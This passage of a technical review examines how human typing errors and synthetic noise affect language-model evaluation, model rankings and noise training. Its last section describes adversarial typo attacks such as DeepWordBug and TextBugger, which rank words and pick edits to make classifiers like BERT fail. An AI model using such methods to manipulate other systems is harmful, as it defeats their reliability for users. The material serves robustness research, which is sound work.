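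The number of messages needed depends on how often the model's result differs between the human and synthetic versions. If it differs for a share q of messages, and the average difference is small, a 95 percent margin of m requires about

n = q × (1.96 / m)²

messages. Hu and colleagues found that simply running the same clean questions twice flipped 7.5 percent of answers. Even if typos added no further variation, a single run would need about 11,500 messages to measure a difference to within half a point, which is roughly the size of the gap they found between neighbouring and random letters. A margin of two points would take about 720 messages, fewer than the 1,190 questions that three people retyped for *NoiseQA*.

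## Whether the two kinds of noise rank models in the same order

Someone choosing between models mainly needs to know which one will do best on users' messages. A test with synthetic noise can identify that model even if it exaggerates the damage. In *Unsure but Certain*, for example, the language model LLaDA solved 76.5 percent of a set of maths problems containing human misspellings, but only 37 percent with swapped letters. If swaps lower every model's score by about the same extra amount, the model that does best on misspellings will still come first. Testing this requires results from at least one other model.

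*Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) makes the same argument about benchmarks whose questions a language model wrote. People often use evaluations to compare models, so ranking models in the same order matters more than giving them the same scores.

### Kendall's tau

Rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. Kendall's tau, a common version, takes every pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

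τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau (τ) is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and if there are no ties, the two rankings put a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of these pairs in the same order.

| Model | Clean score | Score with human errors | Score with keyboard typos | Gap, human errors | Gap, keyboard typos |
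|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 84 | 78 | 6 | 12 |
| B | 80 | 78 | 66 | 2 | 14 |
| C | 70 | 67 | 61 | 3 | 9 |

Ranked by noisy score, the models are in the order A, B, C under both kinds of noise, so tau is 1. Ranked by robustness gap, they are in the order B, C, A under human errors and C, A, B under keyboard typos. Of the three pairs of models, only A and C are in the same order both times, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −1/3.

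### Noisy scores mostly follow clean scores

A buyer should care about a model's score on noisy text, since it makes no difference to users whether a good answer comes from general ability or from tolerance of typos. But if two kinds of noise rank models in the same order by noisy score, that is weak evidence that they affect models in the same way. Model A scores 20 points higher than model C on clean text, so almost any mild noise will leave it ahead.

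The same is true of real models. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) replaced the passages in reading tests with later versions from Wikipedia's edit history. The edits include rewording and new facts as well as spelling changes. On one set of 234 questions, the published scores of 22 large language models on the original and edited passages have a tau of 0.86.

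The ranking of models by share of score lost is much less stable. Falcon-7B lost the smallest share on that set, 6.4 percent, but the largest on a second set of 442 questions, 28.3 percent, even though the noise in both sets came from the same source. Wu and colleagues built both sets from passages that had led older models to make errors, so the losses are larger than ordinary edits would cause.

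The robustness gap also makes weak models look more robust, because they have fewer points to lose. Dividing the noisy score by the clean score corrects for this by measuring the share of the score kept, at least on tests where guessing scores zero.

### Three translation systems in German and Czech

Belinkov and Bisk ran three systems on both German and Czech, with hybrid noise and with keyboard typos.

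| Language and system | BLEU, hybrid noise | BLEU, keyboard | Share kept, hybrid noise | Share kept, keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, charCNN | 14.02 | 6.40 | 40% | 18% |
| German, char2char | 12.68 | 2.96 | 42% | 10% |
| German, Nematus | 10.68 | 0.61 | 31% | 2% |
| Czech, charCNN | 10.20 | 7.13 | 39% | 27% |
| Czech, char2char | 11.42 | 2.88 | 44% | 11% |
| Czech, Nematus | 11.88 | 1.41 | 40% | 5% |

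Ranked by score, the models fall in the same order under both kinds of noise in German (τ = 1) and in opposite orders in Czech (τ = −1). Of the three Czech systems, charCNN scores best on keyboard noise and worst on human errors.

Ranking the models by the share of their score they kept gives less extreme results. In German, charCNN and char2char change places, and tau falls to 1/3. In Czech, tau rises to −1/3, because char2char now beats Nematus under both kinds of noise. The Czech figure is fragile, because with hybrid noise Nematus kept less than one percentage point more of its score than charCNN. If those two changed places, tau would be 1/3.

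With three systems there are only six possible orders, so two unrelated rankings will agree perfectly one time in six and reverse completely just as often. The Czech reversal also has several possible causes besides the kind of typo:

- The Czech errors come from essays by learners, who make many mistakes of inflection and capitalisation. Native speakers' slips might have produced a different order.
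- The human errors altered about half the words and the keyboard typos nearly all of them. Nematus had the best clean score in Czech, which still counts for something when half the words are intact.
- Belinkov and Bisk trained charCNN on talks like those in the test but used ready-made versions of the other two systems. The ranking therefore compares training texts as well as ways of reading letters.

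A change in the noise rate can reverse the order of two models even when the kind of noise stays the same. Suppose one model scores 80 on clean text and loses one point for every percent of words with typos, while another scores 75 and loses half a point. When 5 percent of words have typos, the first model leads by 75 to 72.5. At 20 percent, the second leads by 65 to 60.

### Question answering, classification and search

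Ravichander and colleagues are the most optimistic about synthetic noise. Their four question-answering models ranked in the same order on retyped questions as on synthetic keyboard typos, and they suggest that synthetic test sets could replace natural ones when choosing a model. But five of the six pairs of models were already in that order on clean questions. Both kinds of noise changed only the remaining pair, putting RoBERTa ahead of BERT. When the models are ranked by robustness gap instead, the rankings under the two kinds of noise differ in the order of BERT and BiDAF-ELMo, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.67.

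Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, tested BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo on five tasks. They put at most one error in each text, either a neighbouring-key typo or a misspelling from Wikipedia's list. Kendall's tau between the models' scores under the two kinds of error was 0 for classifying questions, 0.33 for judging the sentiment of film reviews, 0.67 for both recognising names and comparing sentences, and 1 for question answering. Across the five tasks, the two kinds of error gave the same order for 23 of 30 pairs of models.

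The two kinds of noise also ranked 23 of 30 model pairs in the same order by robustness gap, but nearly all of the agreement beyond chance comes from pairs that include ELMo. ELMo, which builds words from their letters, had the lowest clean score on every task and always lost the least under noise. All 15 pairs that include it were ranked the same way, compared with only 8 of the 15 pairs among the other three models, which is about what chance would give.

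The best evidence that synthetic noise ranks models much as natural noise does comes from search. *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues, 2023) tested ten systems that find passages for a query, made by combining two language models with five training methods. The test queries were 6,980 with typos generated by a program and 60 real misspelled ones, which other researchers had corrected by hand. The real queries contain natural errors in the strict sense, unlike the human errors in the other tests. Tau between the synthetic and natural results was 0.87 for scores and 0.91 for robustness gaps.

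The next table compares how well clean scores and synthetic scores predict the order of models on human errors, which these papers leave out. If clean scores predict that order just as well, the synthetic test isn't needed to choose a model.

| Test | Models | Tau, clean scores and human-error scores | Tau, synthetic scores and human-error scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Bisk, German | 3 | 0.33 | 1 |
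| Belinkov and Bisk, Czech | 3 | 0.33 | −1 |
| Ravichander and colleagues | 4 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Moradi and Samwald, average of five tasks | 4 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Tasawong and colleagues | 10 | −0.04 | 0.87 |

Synthetic noise clearly helped predict how models rank on natural noise only in the search test. The ten systems had similar clean scores, but eight had trained on typos from the same generator that made the test typos. That training also improved their results on real misspellings, so a synthetic test could separate the trained systems from the untrained ones. It also ranked the eight trained systems in much the same order as real misspellings did (tau = 0.86). But the systems are variations on two designs, and the test used only 60 queries. Synthetic typos would probably not rank ten unrelated models as accurately.

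### Nine models on WikiTypo

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tested more varied models, fine-tuning nine with 179 million to 13 billion parameters. The three tasks, in up to six languages, were inference (XNLI), classifying spoken commands by what the user wants (SNIPS), and recognizing names (WikiANN). XNLI and SNIPS contained human errors from the WikiTypo list, while WikiANN contained keyboard-aware noise. The average robustness gap ranged from 2.27 points for the largest mT5 model to 4.27 for BLOOM. The table gives the gaps in points.

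| Model | XNLI, human errors | SNIPS, human errors | WikiANN, keyboard noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| mT5, 13 billion | 4.37 | 0.34 | 1.94 |
| mT5, 300 million | 4.48 | 0.94 | 2.01 |
| mT5, 3 billion | 5.14 | 0.27 | 2.57 |
| BLOOM, 7 billion | 5.38 | 0.59 | 8.32 |
| mT5, 1 billion | 5.48 | 0.52 | 2.06 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 5.70 | 0.62 | 4.69 |
| mT5, 580 million | 5.87 | 0.65 | 2.16 |
| XLM-R, 279 million | 6.12 | 0.54 | 3.43 |
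| mBERT, 179 million | 6.47 | 0.72 | 3.87 |

The difference in model rankings between human errors on XNLI and keyboard noise on WikiANN may come from the task rather than the noise. BLOOM is fourth of nine in the first test and by far the worst in the second, and tau between the two sets of results is only 0.44. Tau is even lower, at 0.33, between XNLI and SNIPS, which both used human errors, so a change of task is enough to reorder the models this much.

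The averages also cover different languages, because BLOOM doesn't support German or Turkish and Falcon doesn't support Hindi or Turkish. In English, Spanish and French, which all nine models support, tau is 0.06 between XNLI and WikiANN and 0.17 between XNLI and SNIPS. Both figures are close to what unrelated rankings would give.

BLOOM may have done badly on WikiANN because the task is to recognise names. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues suggest that this puts models trained to predict the next word, such as BLOOM and Falcon, at a disadvantage. The mT5 models have the smallest gaps on WikiANN partly because their clean scores were already low, between 38 and 53, compared with 88 for XLM-R. When the models are ranked by the share of their clean score they keep, XLM-R moves from sixth place to first.

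### Current language models

No published study appears to have ranked current large language models under both human and synthetic typing errors and correlated the two rankings. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models with MulTypo but compared MulTypo with WikiTypo on only one model. Wu and colleagues tested 42 models on natural edits, used synthetic noise only for training, and left the relationship between the two kinds of robustness to future work.

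Newer work on synthetic noise suggests that model rankings change easily. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) found that typos in legal questions hurt some models more than others, perhaps enough to change their order, though it calls the evidence preliminary. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on a French benchmark. Larger models kept more of their accuracy under heavy noise but showed no consistent advantage in the Brier score, which also penalises misplaced confidence, so the order of models can depend on the measure.

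Which models lose more accuracy can also depend on the language. Zhao and colleagues found that, at a typo rate of 10 percent, the Gemma models' average score in English rose by 2 percent, while the Qwen models' fell by 5.6 percent. In Russian, Gemma's score fell by 11.9 percent and Qwen's by 4.7 percent.

The older results may not apply to current models. ELMo and charCNN build words from their letters, while BERT and Nematus use fragments of words, which may explain why typos affected them so differently. Today's leading models are more alike in how they break up words, and GPT-5.2 lost less than a point on MMLU at a typo rate of 10 percent. If its competitors lose equally little, their ranking by robustness gap will be mostly due to chance, so a buyer can ignore it.

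### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would need far more than three or four models. If two rankings of n models are unrelated, tau varies around zero with a standard deviation of

√[2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))].

If the two rankings were unrelated, Kendall's tau between them would fall within about ±0.49 of zero 95 percent of the time with 10 models, ±0.32 with 20, and ±0.25 with 30. Twenty models is a reasonable minimum, provided they come from many developers, since versions of one model tend to move up or down the rankings together. Several should have nearly equal scores on clean text, because two models whose clean scores are far apart will rank in the same order under either kind of noise.

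Every model should answer the same messages in a corrected version, a version with human errors, and a version with synthetic errors matched to the human ones. Matching the errors rules out the reversals in ranking that different error rates can cause, and using the same messages rules out the change of task that confounds the WikiTypo comparison.

The synthetic errors need several random draws. Tasawong and colleagues averaged results over ten misspelled versions of each query, as did *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024). Comparing separate draws also shows how high tau could be. If the model rankings from two draws of the same program have a tau of only 0.8, then a tau of 0.75 between human and synthetic errors is close to the highest one could expect. Splitting the human-error messages into random halves gives the same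 kind of check for human errors.

Ranking by robustness gap takes many messages, because each comparison of two models involves two gaps. If a model's answer changes between the clean and noisy versions for a share q of messages, a 95 percent margin of m on the difference between two models' gaps requires about

n = 2q × (1.96 / m)²

messages, assuming that the two models' changes are independent. With q at the 7.5 percent that Hu and colleagues saw from merely rerunning the same questions, a margin of one point takes about 5,800 messages.

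Researchers should report a confidence interval for tau. They can resample the test messages with replacement, recompute both rankings and tau, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the tau values is an approximate interval for these particular models. To generalize to future models, they would also have to resample the developers. They should compute tau between the clean and natural-noise rankings in the same way, and recommend synthetic noise for choosing models only if its tau is reliably higher.

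Finally, the study should report how far the model that does best on synthetic noise falls below the best model on natural noise, because tau counts a swap between two nearly equal models as heavily as any other. In Moradi and Samwald's tests, the model with the best keyboard score was also the best on listed misspellings in three of the five tasks. In the other two, it scored 0.4 and 1.5 points below the best model on those misspellings.

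## Training on synthetic noise and testing on human errors

Training a model on text with random typos may also help it handle human errors. If it does, the two kinds of error must have features in common that the model can learn. Researchers usually train this way because human errors are hard to collect. *KeySense*, for example, generates its training errors because records of hands-down typing are sparse and uneven.

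One way to measure the benefit is the share of the lost score that noise training recovers:

recovered share = (N₁ − N₀) / (C₀ − N₀),

where C₀ and N₀ are the clean and noisy scores of a model trained on clean text, and N₁ is the noisy score after noise training. If a model scores 40 on clean text and 20 on misspelled text, and noise training raises the 20 to 25, it has recovered a quarter of the loss.

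If training on synthetic noise improves a model's score on human errors, that is only indirect evidence that the two kinds of noise are alike. Transfer often depends on which noise the model was trained on, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. Belinkov and Bisk's French charCNN system scored 39.46 on text with swapped letters after training on fully scrambled words, but 2.72 on fully scrambled words after training on swaps. Training on noise can also improve a model in general by reducing memorisation of the training text, in which case the score on clean text rises too.

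### Belinkov and Bisk's training matrix

Belinkov and Bisk made one noisy copy of the training text for each kind of noise, altering every word they could. They trained charCNN on each copy and on mixtures, then tested each trained model on every kind of noise. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Trained on | French, human errors | German, human errors | Czech, human errors | French, clean text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
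| Clean text | 17.42 | 14.02 | 10.20 | 42.54 |
| Swaps | 16.43 | 13.37 | 9.03 | 39.01 |
| Full scrambles | 16.63 | 14.47 | 8.10 | 39.53 |
| Keyboard typos | 16.86 | 13.88 | 10.16 | 38.49 |
| Full scrambles and keyboard typos | 18.71 | 15.59 | 8.72 | 39.23 |
| Human errors | 36.00 | 34.59 | 21.64 | 28.77 |
| Scrambles, keyboard typos and human errors | 31.77 | 31.60 | 18.38 | 36.97 |

In French, training on scrambles and keyboard typos together recovered 5 percent of the loss, while training on human errors recovered 74 percent. Belinkov and Bisk conclude that natural noise is very different from synthetic noise.

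But training on one kind of synthetic noise hardly helped with another kind either. In French, training on keyboard typos left the score on swaps almost unchanged (10.56, against 10.52 after clean training), and training on swaps lowered the score on keyboard typos from 8.26 to 4.85. Swaps and keyboard typos are both small slips in otherwise intact words, yet by this test they differ from each other about as much as they differ from human errors. The lack of transfer may therefore have more to do with how charCNN learned than with anything special about human errors.

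### A milder mixture of random typos

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) got a much better result on the same translation benchmark. They left 60 percent of the training words clean and gave each of four edits (deletion, insertion, replacement and swap) a 10 percent chance. They drew new typos on each pass through the training text and again tested on hybrid noise.

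The next table shows how much the noise training changed the BLEU score. The lowest error rate appears only in Karpukhin and colleagues' preprint.

| Words with a human error (German, French, Czech) | German | French | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.67 | +0.33 | −0.39 |
| 2.4%, 3.3%, 1.6% | +0.22 | +1.15 | −0.12 |
| 9.7%, 13.5%, 6.1% | +3.39 | +3.59 | +0.60 |
| 39.4%, 53.7%, 24.5% | +10.85 | +7.95 | +2.27 |

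At the highest rate, the German score rose from 12.49 to 23.34, recovering half of the loss, compared with 28 percent in French and 21 percent in Czech. These are large gains from training on typos generated without regard to keyboard layout or the sounds of the language.

At everyday error rates, training on synthetic noise brings almost no gain. By linear interpolation between the measured points, it starts to help when about 2 percent of words in German or Czech text contain an error. That is more than the 0.77 percent Kleinberg and colleagues found in advice texts, but less than typing tests suggest for phones. This threshold is approximate because differences of a few tenths of a BLEU point may be due to chance.

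Karpukhin and colleagues also trained on each edit alone and on the mixture with that edit left out. On German at the highest error rate, training on clean text scored 12.49 and training on the full mixture scored 23.34.

| Edit | Trained on this edit alone | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Replacement | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

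Training on deletions helps most, followed by insertions. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that these edits shift the remaining letters, which forces the model to recognise letter patterns at unusual distances. Replacements hurt slightly on their own but add three points when included in the mixture. Comparing single edits with the full mixture is not quite fair to the single edits, because each altered 10 percent of the training words while the mixture altered 40 percent.

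The benefit was larger where the random edits resembled the human errors. A single edit of one of the four types could produce 66 percent of the inserted errors in German, 55 percent in Czech and 36 percent in French, yet Czech had the lowest recovery. Most of the single-edit errors in Czech are replacements, such as one consonant for a similar-sounding one, and random replacement seldom picks the right letter. Without replacements, the shares are 49 percent in German, 26 percent in French and 13 percent in Czech, which is the same order as the recovery. The pattern is plausible, but three languages are too few to establish it.

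### No clear gain on Reddit posts

The same training did not clearly improve scores on MTNT, a set of Reddit posts and their translations. The score for English to French fell from 21.1 to 20.6, while the score for French to English rose from 23.6 to 24.1.

This is weak evidence against transfer, because MTNT contains few typos. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) cites an estimate that 2.18 percent of MTNT's English words are misspelled. At about that error rate in the German test, noise training gained only 0.22 points, which is too little to notice here. Much of what makes the posts hard to translate is slang, names and deliberate short forms such as "catho" for "catholique", which random typos don't imitate.

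In *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019) raised scores on MTNT. They added emoticons, common words and profanity as well as spelling noise, but according to Karpukhin and colleagues, Vaibhav and Singh's team did not measure the effect of the spelling noise separately.

### Misspellings that appear in both training and test

Belinkov and Bisk used the same list of human errors for training and testing, so the high scores after training on human errors may come from memorising the list. The German list has 1,344 words with an average of 2.5 misspellings each, or about 3,400 misspellings. They replaced 37 percent of about 4 million training words, so each misspelling appeared about 440 times on average, compared with about 62 times in Czech and 12 in French. In German, where the repetition was greatest, training on human errors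 recovered 99 percent of the score lost to those errors.

The scores on clean text also suggest that charCNN memorised the misspellings as ordinary vocabulary. After training on human errors, it translated misspelled French better than correct French (36.00 versus 28.77). The program that inserted the errors replaced listed words wherever they occurred, so the model rarely if ever saw their correct spellings.

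Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge the overlap but report that the share of test words missing from the training text was about the same with human errors in both texts as with clean text in both. That share rose with every type of synthetic noise. The concern remains, because this means the misspellings in the test were about as familiar to the model as correct words normally are.

To avoid testing on misspellings seen in training, Karpukhin and colleagues split the list of human errors and used one part for training and the other for testing. Training on human errors then worked about as well as training on clean text. They suggest that the list had too little variety for the model to learn anything general. They do not give the scores, so the size of any remaining benefit is unknown. But if human errors don't prepare a model for other human errors, the gap between 18.71 and 36.00 in Belinkov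 and Bisk's table is mostly due to the model having already seen the test's misspellings.

A fair split between training and test data would keep all misspellings of a word in the same set, since a model that has learned "recieve" may find "receeve" easier. For natural errors, it should also keep each writer's text in only one set, because people repeat their own mistakes.

### Noise rate, mixture and architecture

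The overlap explains why human errors seemed such good training material, but it doesn't explain why random typos helped in one experiment and barely helped in the other. The choice of edits is the best-supported explanation for this difference. Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise included no deletions or insertions. When Karpukhin and colleagues removed only deletions from their mixture, the recovered share in German fell from 50 to 11 percent, close to the 8 percent that Belinkov and Bisk got from scrambles and keyboard typos.

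The amount of noise probably matters too. A model that sees almost no intact words has little chance to learn what the damaged ones stand for, and it can memorise typos that never change. In French, Belinkov and Bisk's mixture of scrambles and keyboard typos lowered the score on clean text by 3.3 points, while Karpukhin and colleagues' milder mixture raised it by 0.3. Neither team varied the noise rate while keeping the mixture the same, so the size of this effect is unclear.

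The effect of architecture is harder to judge. Both models read words through filters that detect short sequences of letters, but the rest of charCNN is an older recurrent network, while Karpukhin and colleagues used a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Architecture can determine whether noise training works at all. Belinkov and Bisk also built a model that represents a word by the average of its letters. After training on German keyboard typos, it scored 8.84 on the same kind of typo, while charCNN scored 33.28.

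### Training on noise fitted to human errors

Náplava and colleagues trained models on a mixture of clean text and noise from KaziText, a generator they fitted to corrected essays and web discussions. Their best test uses 2,223 Czech sentences that people typed into a translation website, along with corrected versions. The errors in these sentences are natural in the strict sense, so the training and test texts share no list of errors.

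| System | Original sentences | Corrected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained with KaziText noise | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Clean training, with a grammar corrector run first | 44.1 | 50.4 |

Noise training cut the robustness gap from 7.6 BLEU points to 3.5. It's unclear how much of this improvement comes from handling typing errors better, because KaziText also removes accents, which Czech users often leave out online. In a separate test, removing every accent lowered the score of the model trained on clean text by about ten points. Náplava and colleagues did not train a model on uniform random noise, so we can't tell whether noise fitted to human errors works any better.

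Their tests in other tasks and languages used KaziText for both training and testing, with error probabilities estimated from separate sets of essays. These tests show that a model can learn this kind of noise, but not that the learning transfers to real errors. For grammatical analysis of Czech, the best training noise rate was close to the rate in the test. Training on noise worked better than using a corrector in translation, where training data is plentiful, and worse in grammatical analysis and name recognition, where data is scarce. Models trained on clean text were ahead only when errors affected at most about 5 percent of words.

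Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, tested whether training on synthetic misspellings helps a model handle human ones. The model, BERT, had to label the words that give the city, date and other details in requests such as flight bookings. For training, a program that combines keyboard layout with human error statistics misspelled 20 percent of the words. In the test, 15 percent of the words had human misspellings from the Birkbeck lists. Training on the synthetic misspellings raised the score on this test from 87.0 to 94.3 for one set of requests and from 91.2 to 95.3 for another, with almost no change on clean text.

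In Tasawong and colleagues' search experiments, the best BERT-based system trained on generated typos recovered 62 percent of the performance lost to such typos and 38 percent of that lost to real misspelled queries. A version that reads words letter by letter recovered 79 and 70 percent, respectively. All eight noise-trained systems recovered a larger share on generated typos. The two tests use different queries and measures, so only the direction of the difference is very informative.

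| Study and task | Training noise | Human errors in the test | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Bisk, translation | Scrambles and keyboard typos | From lists | 5% French, 8% German, −9% Czech |
| Karpukhin and colleagues, translation | Four random edits | From lists | 28% French, 50% German, 21% Czech |
| Náplava and colleagues, translation | Fitted to corrected texts | Natural | 49% Czech |
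| Krone and colleagues, marking words in requests | Keyboard layout and human statistics | From lists | 80% to 85% English |
| Tasawong and colleagues, search | Random and keyboard typos | Natural | 27% to 70% English |

In the four studies other than Belinkov and Bisk's, training on synthetic noise recovered a good part of the performance lost to human errors, even though the noise didn't closely reproduce those errors. Transfer therefore doesn't require a realistic noise generator.

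### Language models that have already seen typos

Large language models learn from web text that already contains human typos, so extra training on noise helps them less. Peters and Martins compared OPUS, a family of small translation models, with larger systems using COMET, a translation quality score computed by a neural network. On clean English-to-French text, OPUS scored only about one point below GPT-3.5. Based on their fitted lines, a character swap in every word would lower the score by 71 points for OPUS, 19 for the 7-billion-parameter model Tower and 4 for GPT-3.5. None of the open models they tested was trained specifically to handle noise.

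Human errors also reduced translation quality less for the larger models. Peters and Martins translated tweets from English to German, in both their original form and a manually corrected one. Estimated quality was lower for the originals, by 6.5 points with OPUS, 1.7 with Tower and 1.2 with GPT-3.5.

Exposure to typos is a plausible reason, but some evidence counts against it. Krone and colleagues gave BERT extra general training on text with 5 percent of words misspelled, then taught it the task with clean examples. Its scores on human misspellings barely changed, from 87.0 to 86.8 and from 91.2 to 91.9. Including typos in the task examples helped far more. The extra training was tiny by language model standards, so the result may not carry over. It is consistent, though, with Zhao and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raises scores on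 clean text but may make the model more vulnerable to typos. They also found that adding more worked examples to the prompt did not help.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, added noise to instruction-tuning data. They trained two Qwen and two Llama models on about 123,000 instructions, altering up to 100% of them using six methods. One method added a random typo to a quarter of the words, and the others deleted, shuffled, replaced or inserted words. On altered MMLU questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama gained the most, 1.4 points (from 71.4 to 72.8), and it also gained 0.5 points on clean questions. The other three models gained half a point or less.

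This study tested its models only on the six kinds of noise they were trained on, and it did not report a separate score for typos. Its maths results are also hard to interpret. The smaller Qwen model's accuracy was about 13 percent when a quarter of the instructions were altered but about 45 percent when all of them were, which suggests a problem with the scoring.

Correcting the prompt may work better than training on noise. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) compared several defences on classification tasks and found that having the model correct the instruction worked best on average. This study, too, tested artificial changes rather than users' own errors.

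Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct recent test on human errors. In *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, they trained Google's small model Gemini Nano to correct what people type on a phone keyboard. A larger Gemini model added grammatical errors to clean sentences, and a rule-based program added swaps, missing letters, repeated letters and slips to nearby keys. The table gives the share of corrections that another model judged acceptable.

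| Training data | Test set from the older generator | Test set from the new generator |
|---|---|---|
| Older generated data | 68.7% | 71.4% |
| New generated data | 66.6% | 87.5% |
| New data, then old data mixed with selected new data | 70.5% | 85.8% |

Training on the new data alone raised the score by 16 points on the same kind of errors and lowered it by two on the older kind. Google then gave the model in the last row to some of its users. Measures such as how often people accepted a correction rose by 2.5 to 7.2 percent over the older model, while the score on the new test set had risen by a relative 20 percent. User acceptance and approval by another model are different measures, but the contrast is a good reason to distrust gains on the kind of noise a model was trained on.

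The live test covers natural errors, but it measures error correction rather than how well a model answers misspelled questions. It also can't separate typing errors from grammatical ones. No published study appears to have trained a current large language model to answer questions with synthetic typos and then tested it on questions with human errors kept out of training. Such training could raise GPT-5.2's MMLU score only slightly, because a moderate rate of typos barely lowers it.

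## Typos chosen to make a model fail, compared with human and random typos

To find an adversarial typo, a program tries many typos on a particular model and keeps one that makes it fail. Such typos can do far more damage than the noise discussed so far, which doesn't depend on the model under test. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and it got 90.3 percent of clean reviews right. Accuracy fell to 45.8 percent when a program could search for the most harmful single-character change in each review.

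### Average loss and worst-case loss

A user who makes a typo draws one error from a distribution, so what matters over many users is the average loss, the expected robustness gap G defined earlier. An attacker can compare many typos and use the worst one. If A(t) is the set of corrupted versions of text t that the test permits, the worst-case gap for that text is

G_max(t) = max [s(t) − s(t′)], over all t′ in A(t).

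The result for a benchmark is the average of this maximum over all its questions. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) calls the same quantity "adversarial risk", but measures it with a loss instead of a score. The formula no longer includes the probabilities Q, so a typo that one user in a million makes counts as much as "teh", as long as the set includes both.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly, but 2 percent of the permitted typos would make it answer wrongly.

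- One random typo makes it fail 2 percent of the time.
- Fifty independent tries find a failure with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent.
- A search through all permitted typos always finds one.

The full search would still succeed if only one permitted typo in 100,000 changed the answer. A worst-case score therefore counts the questions that have at least one such typo. An average score also depends on how many such typos each question has, so two models can have the same worst-case score and very different averages.

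Repeated tries can also produce false failures, by the same arithmetic. Language models often vary their answers from run to run, as in Hu and colleagues' reruns of clean questions. If a model answers a question wrongly 2 percent of the time by chance, 50 tries with harmless typos will produce at least one wrong answer 64 percent of the time. Researchers who search for damaging typos by checking the model's answers should retest each typo they find on fresh runs, and run the clean question equally often for comparison.

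One experiment can measure both average-case and worst-case performance. *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure that samples altered versions of each text, then takes the mean score for an average-case test or the lowest score for a worst-case test. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a standard between the two, which lets a model fail on a small proportion of the permitted changes. If that proportion were set at 5 percent, the model in the example would pass.

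### How search programs pick words and edits

Checking every possible combination of typos quickly becomes impractical. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) let each letter be replaced by only one neighbouring key, with up to three replacements per review. The short review "you 've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, which gives 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 misspelled versions. The longest review in their test had more than 1.4 million.

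Most programs therefore estimate which words most affect the model's output and misspell those. DeepWordBug, an early example from *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), can do this without access to the model's inner workings. In one version, it replaces each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and records how much the model's confidence drops. It then makes a random letter edit in each of the words whose replacement caused the largest drops.

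Gao and colleagues also made the same edits in randomly chosen words, so their comparison isolates the effect of which words are misspelled. They allowed up to 30 edits in Yelp reviews that averaged about 130 words. A word-based network scored 95.9 percent on the clean reviews, 95.4 percent with random words misspelled and 34.5 percent with words chosen by the most effective ranking.

Another of their results is hard to believe. On news items of about 40 words, 30 random edits lowered the same network's score by about one point, while 30 targeted edits lowered it by 69. But 30 words drawn at random from 40 would include about three quarters of the targeted ones. Perhaps the random program changed fewer words than its limit allowed.

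*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) also selects the edit. For each important word, it tries an inserted space, a missing letter, swapped letters, a replaced character and a word of similar meaning, then keeps whichever lowers the model's confidence most. On long film reviews, it changed 6.9 percent of the words and made a recurrent network misclassify 86.7 percent of the reviews. Changing 10 percent of the words at random made the network misclassify 0.8 percent. Not all of TextBugger's changes are typos, since it can replace whole words or write "0" for "o".

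Pruthi and colleagues checked every permitted single edit. They left function words, words shorter than four letters, and the first and last letters of words unchanged. To make two edits, their program kept the most damaging single edit and searched for a second, which lowered BERT's accuracy to 24.6 percent. The program didn't check every pair of edits, so another pair could lower accuracy further.

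The type of edit mattered in an unexpected way:

| Permitted edit (one per review) | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Swap | 64.1% |
| Deletion | 59.2% |
| Neighbouring key | 54.3% |
| Insertion | 46.2% |

Insertions did the most harm here and swaps the least, whereas in Hu and colleagues' average-case test insertions did slightly less harm than swaps. The models and tasks differ, but a likely reason is that there are more possible insertions than swaps. Two neighbouring letters can be swapped in only one way, while a program can insert any of a couple of dozen letters between them. With more letters to try, the program is more likely to find one that does serious harm, even if a typical insertion does little.

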